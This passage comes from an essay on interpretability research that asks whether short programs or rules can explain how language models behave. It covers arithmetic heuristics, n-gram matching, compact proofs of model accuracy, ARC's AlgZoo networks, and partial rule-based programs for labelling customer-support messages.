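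*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues for a more compact account, in which three models add with a single "Clock" algorithm. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, a kind of spiral, and combine two points into the point for the numbers' sum, much as turning a clock's hand adds hours. The two accounts may be compatible, because a neuron that is active for a range of answers could be responding to one part of the helix. The evidence for the helix is about addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied all four basic operations.

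Even if one account is right about bare sums, it may not cover sums in other forms. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a set of attention connections found for direct arithmetic failed on word problems and code. Similar rules seem to appear in other numerical tasks, such as comparing quantities (*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, 2026).

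*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tries to match a model's next-word predictions on ordinary text with rules based on short sequences of tokens, or n-grams. Each rule keeps some recent tokens, ignores others and lets some stand for any token, then looks up what usually came next in the training data. For example, after "Roxy loved to", a small model trained on children's stories predicted "play", as did a rule that matched a full stop, any word, and then "loved to".

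The best rule matched the model's top prediction 30% of the time with one token of context and 78% of the time with up to seven. But Nguyen chose the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the model predicted, so the 78% doesn't measure any program's agreement with the model. A method that chose its rule beforehand, using the longest recent sequence found in the training data, agreed only 57% of the time. Nguyen therefore calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. Even the method that reached 57% isn't a short program, because its rules rely on counts from 480 million tokens of stories.

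Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this work to 1,418 snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability each model assigned to the actual words of a text. In the best case, three quantities explained 98% of the variation: how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. As training went on, the models' predictions moved away from the shortest n-grams, and larger models moved further.

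### Short explanations and guarantees

An agreement rate based on a sample of inputs is an estimate and may miss rare failures. A proof can cover every input, but it may take far too long to compute. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

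The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the fact that each network attends most to the largest number and copies it. The researchers showed, for example, that if a network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on other lists made from the same numbers, which leaves far fewer lists to check.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
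|---|---|---|
| Check every input | About 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were 99.9% accurate in every case. The guarantees were lower because a proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. In one attempt, the researchers replaced several of a network's tables of numbers with simpler versions. Each replacement caused only a small error, but assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way made the guarantee worthless. The same problem would arise for an explanatory program with thousands of unexplained exceptions, because a proof would have to check each exception or assume that the program is wrong about all of them.

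Later researchers have applied the approach to other mathematical tasks, but not yet to whole language models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to generate the proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a network that describes activations in many layers using one shared set of features. The resulting guarantees are informative for single feed-forward layers but not for a whole model. Much of the error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Training the crosscoder to reduce such overlaps raised that share to 80%, but the crosscoder then reproduced the activations less accurately.

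Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated guaranteed limits on the error from replacing one layer of models such as GPT-2 with a simpler network. Special training lowered the limit by about 90% for one layer, but their methods can't yet handle a whole model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues similar guarantees for circuits.

Even a simple task can leave a network hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, published ARC's *AlgZoo* in January 2026 as a set of tiny networks for others to interpret. One of them finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. One line of Python can do this task:

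```python
return sorted(range(len(xs)), key=lambda i: xs[i])[-2]
```

The network has only 432 parameters and gives the right answer 95.3% of the time, so this line matches its output equally often. Yet ARC could not fully explain why the network is so accurate. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less understood had 32 parameters. ARC's standard resembles two-part description length, since it adds together the surprising facts an explanation relies on and whatever remains surprising afterwards.

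### Context, interactions and new versions

Everyday tasks also involve more context than toy rules do. In Nguyen's experiment, the seventh token of context still added 4 percentage points of agreement, and a support conversation can contain thousands of tokens. A condition near the start may change how the model treats a message near the end, so there are far more possible rules to search.

Conditions can also interact. If 20 yes-or-no features affected a label independently, 20 weights might describe the behaviour. But there are 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three, and any of them could have an effect of its own. For instance, a model might label an angry message urgent only when the customer runs a business and the message mentions money. A search that adds one condition at a time may stop because none of the three helps on its own.

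Exact wording can matter even when the meaning stays the same. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-word prediction changed 21% of the time. As with reordered options, a program that gives the same answer to both versions will be wrong on at least one of them whenever the prediction changes, so it can agree with GPT-2 at most about 90% of the time. To do better, it would need rules about particular words as well as meanings.

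When a company replaces its model, some of this work may have to be redone. Nguyen trained the same model five times on the same stories, changing only their order. N-gram rules tended to work well where the five models agreed, even for rare sequences, but no single rule could match all five where they disagreed. This suggests that a program's common rules may carry over to the next version better than its exceptions do, although real updates usually change much more than the order of the data.

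Nikankin and colleagues also found that neurons gained and lost rules during the training of Pythia-6.9B. At earlier stages, an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution came from neurons that kept their rules until the end of training, and the rest came from neurons that later lost theirs.

Finally, there is a limit to how many rules a person can read and remember. At ten seconds per rule, reading 1,000 rules takes almost three hours, and by the end the reader will have forgotten most of them. The chess models that Poesia and Sampaio built have up to 50,000 lines of feature code, which is far beyond this limit. A program that long can still predict a model's answers, and a reader can look up the rule behind a particular answer, but nobody can use the program to understand the behaviour as a whole.

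### How programs could cover more

Part of the problem should shrink as models get better at writing code. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, GPT-5-Thinking went from fully recovering one rule to recovering ten just by being given tools, and newer models have since done better. Better search will help wherever a short program exists, but not when a behaviour consists of thousands of unrelated rules, because no short program can describe it.

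Reusable functions can make a long program shorter. If 40 rules each need the same 300-bit test for whether a customer has lost access, writing the test out every time takes 12,000 bits. Defining it once and using a 10-bit name for it in each rule takes 700. The reader also needs to understand the test only once. Poesia and Sampaio point to PoE-World, a 2025 system built from many small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of how an environment behaves. A separate model learns how much weight to give each program. The small programs are easier to write and check, but a reader still has to work out what happens when several of them apply.

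An analyst can also choose a narrower behaviour. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) explains many of the mistakes that language models make in addition with one rule: when they write a digit, they look only one column ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the model has to write the hundreds digit first. The next column gives 4 + 5 = 9, which seems to carry nothing, but 7 + 5 in the last column carries a 1, which turns the 9 into 10 and the first digit from 3 into 4. A model that looks only one column ahead can miss this. The rule fits in a few lines of code and doesn't need to describe anything else the models do. It also helps explain why models do worse as they add more numbers together.

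A partial program applies the same idea within a task by answering only where it has a rule. Singhal and colleagues' method could never choose one, because it discards any program that fails to return an answer for every example. The support analyst might write:

```python
def label(message):
    text = message.lower()
    if "thank you for fixing" in text:
        return "not urgent"
    if "outage" in text or "log in" in text:
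        return "urgent"
    return None    # no prediction
```

Suppose this program answers 50 of 200 new messages and matches the model on 48. She should report its coverage, 25%, and its agreement rate on the messages it answers, 96%. Either figure alone could mislead, since a program can reach 100% agreement by answering one easy message. She should also compare the program with a baseline that gives the same answer to all 50 messages. Before she sees the test results, she should set the conditions under which the program returns `None`.

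In the example with 10,000 rules, a partial program with the top 100 rules would answer 53% of cases and return `None` for the other 47%. A complete program of similar length would have to guess in those cases, and its readers couldn't tell the guesses from the answers that a rule supports. With the partial program, the company could have a person check the messages that return `None`, and the analyst could search them for her next rule.
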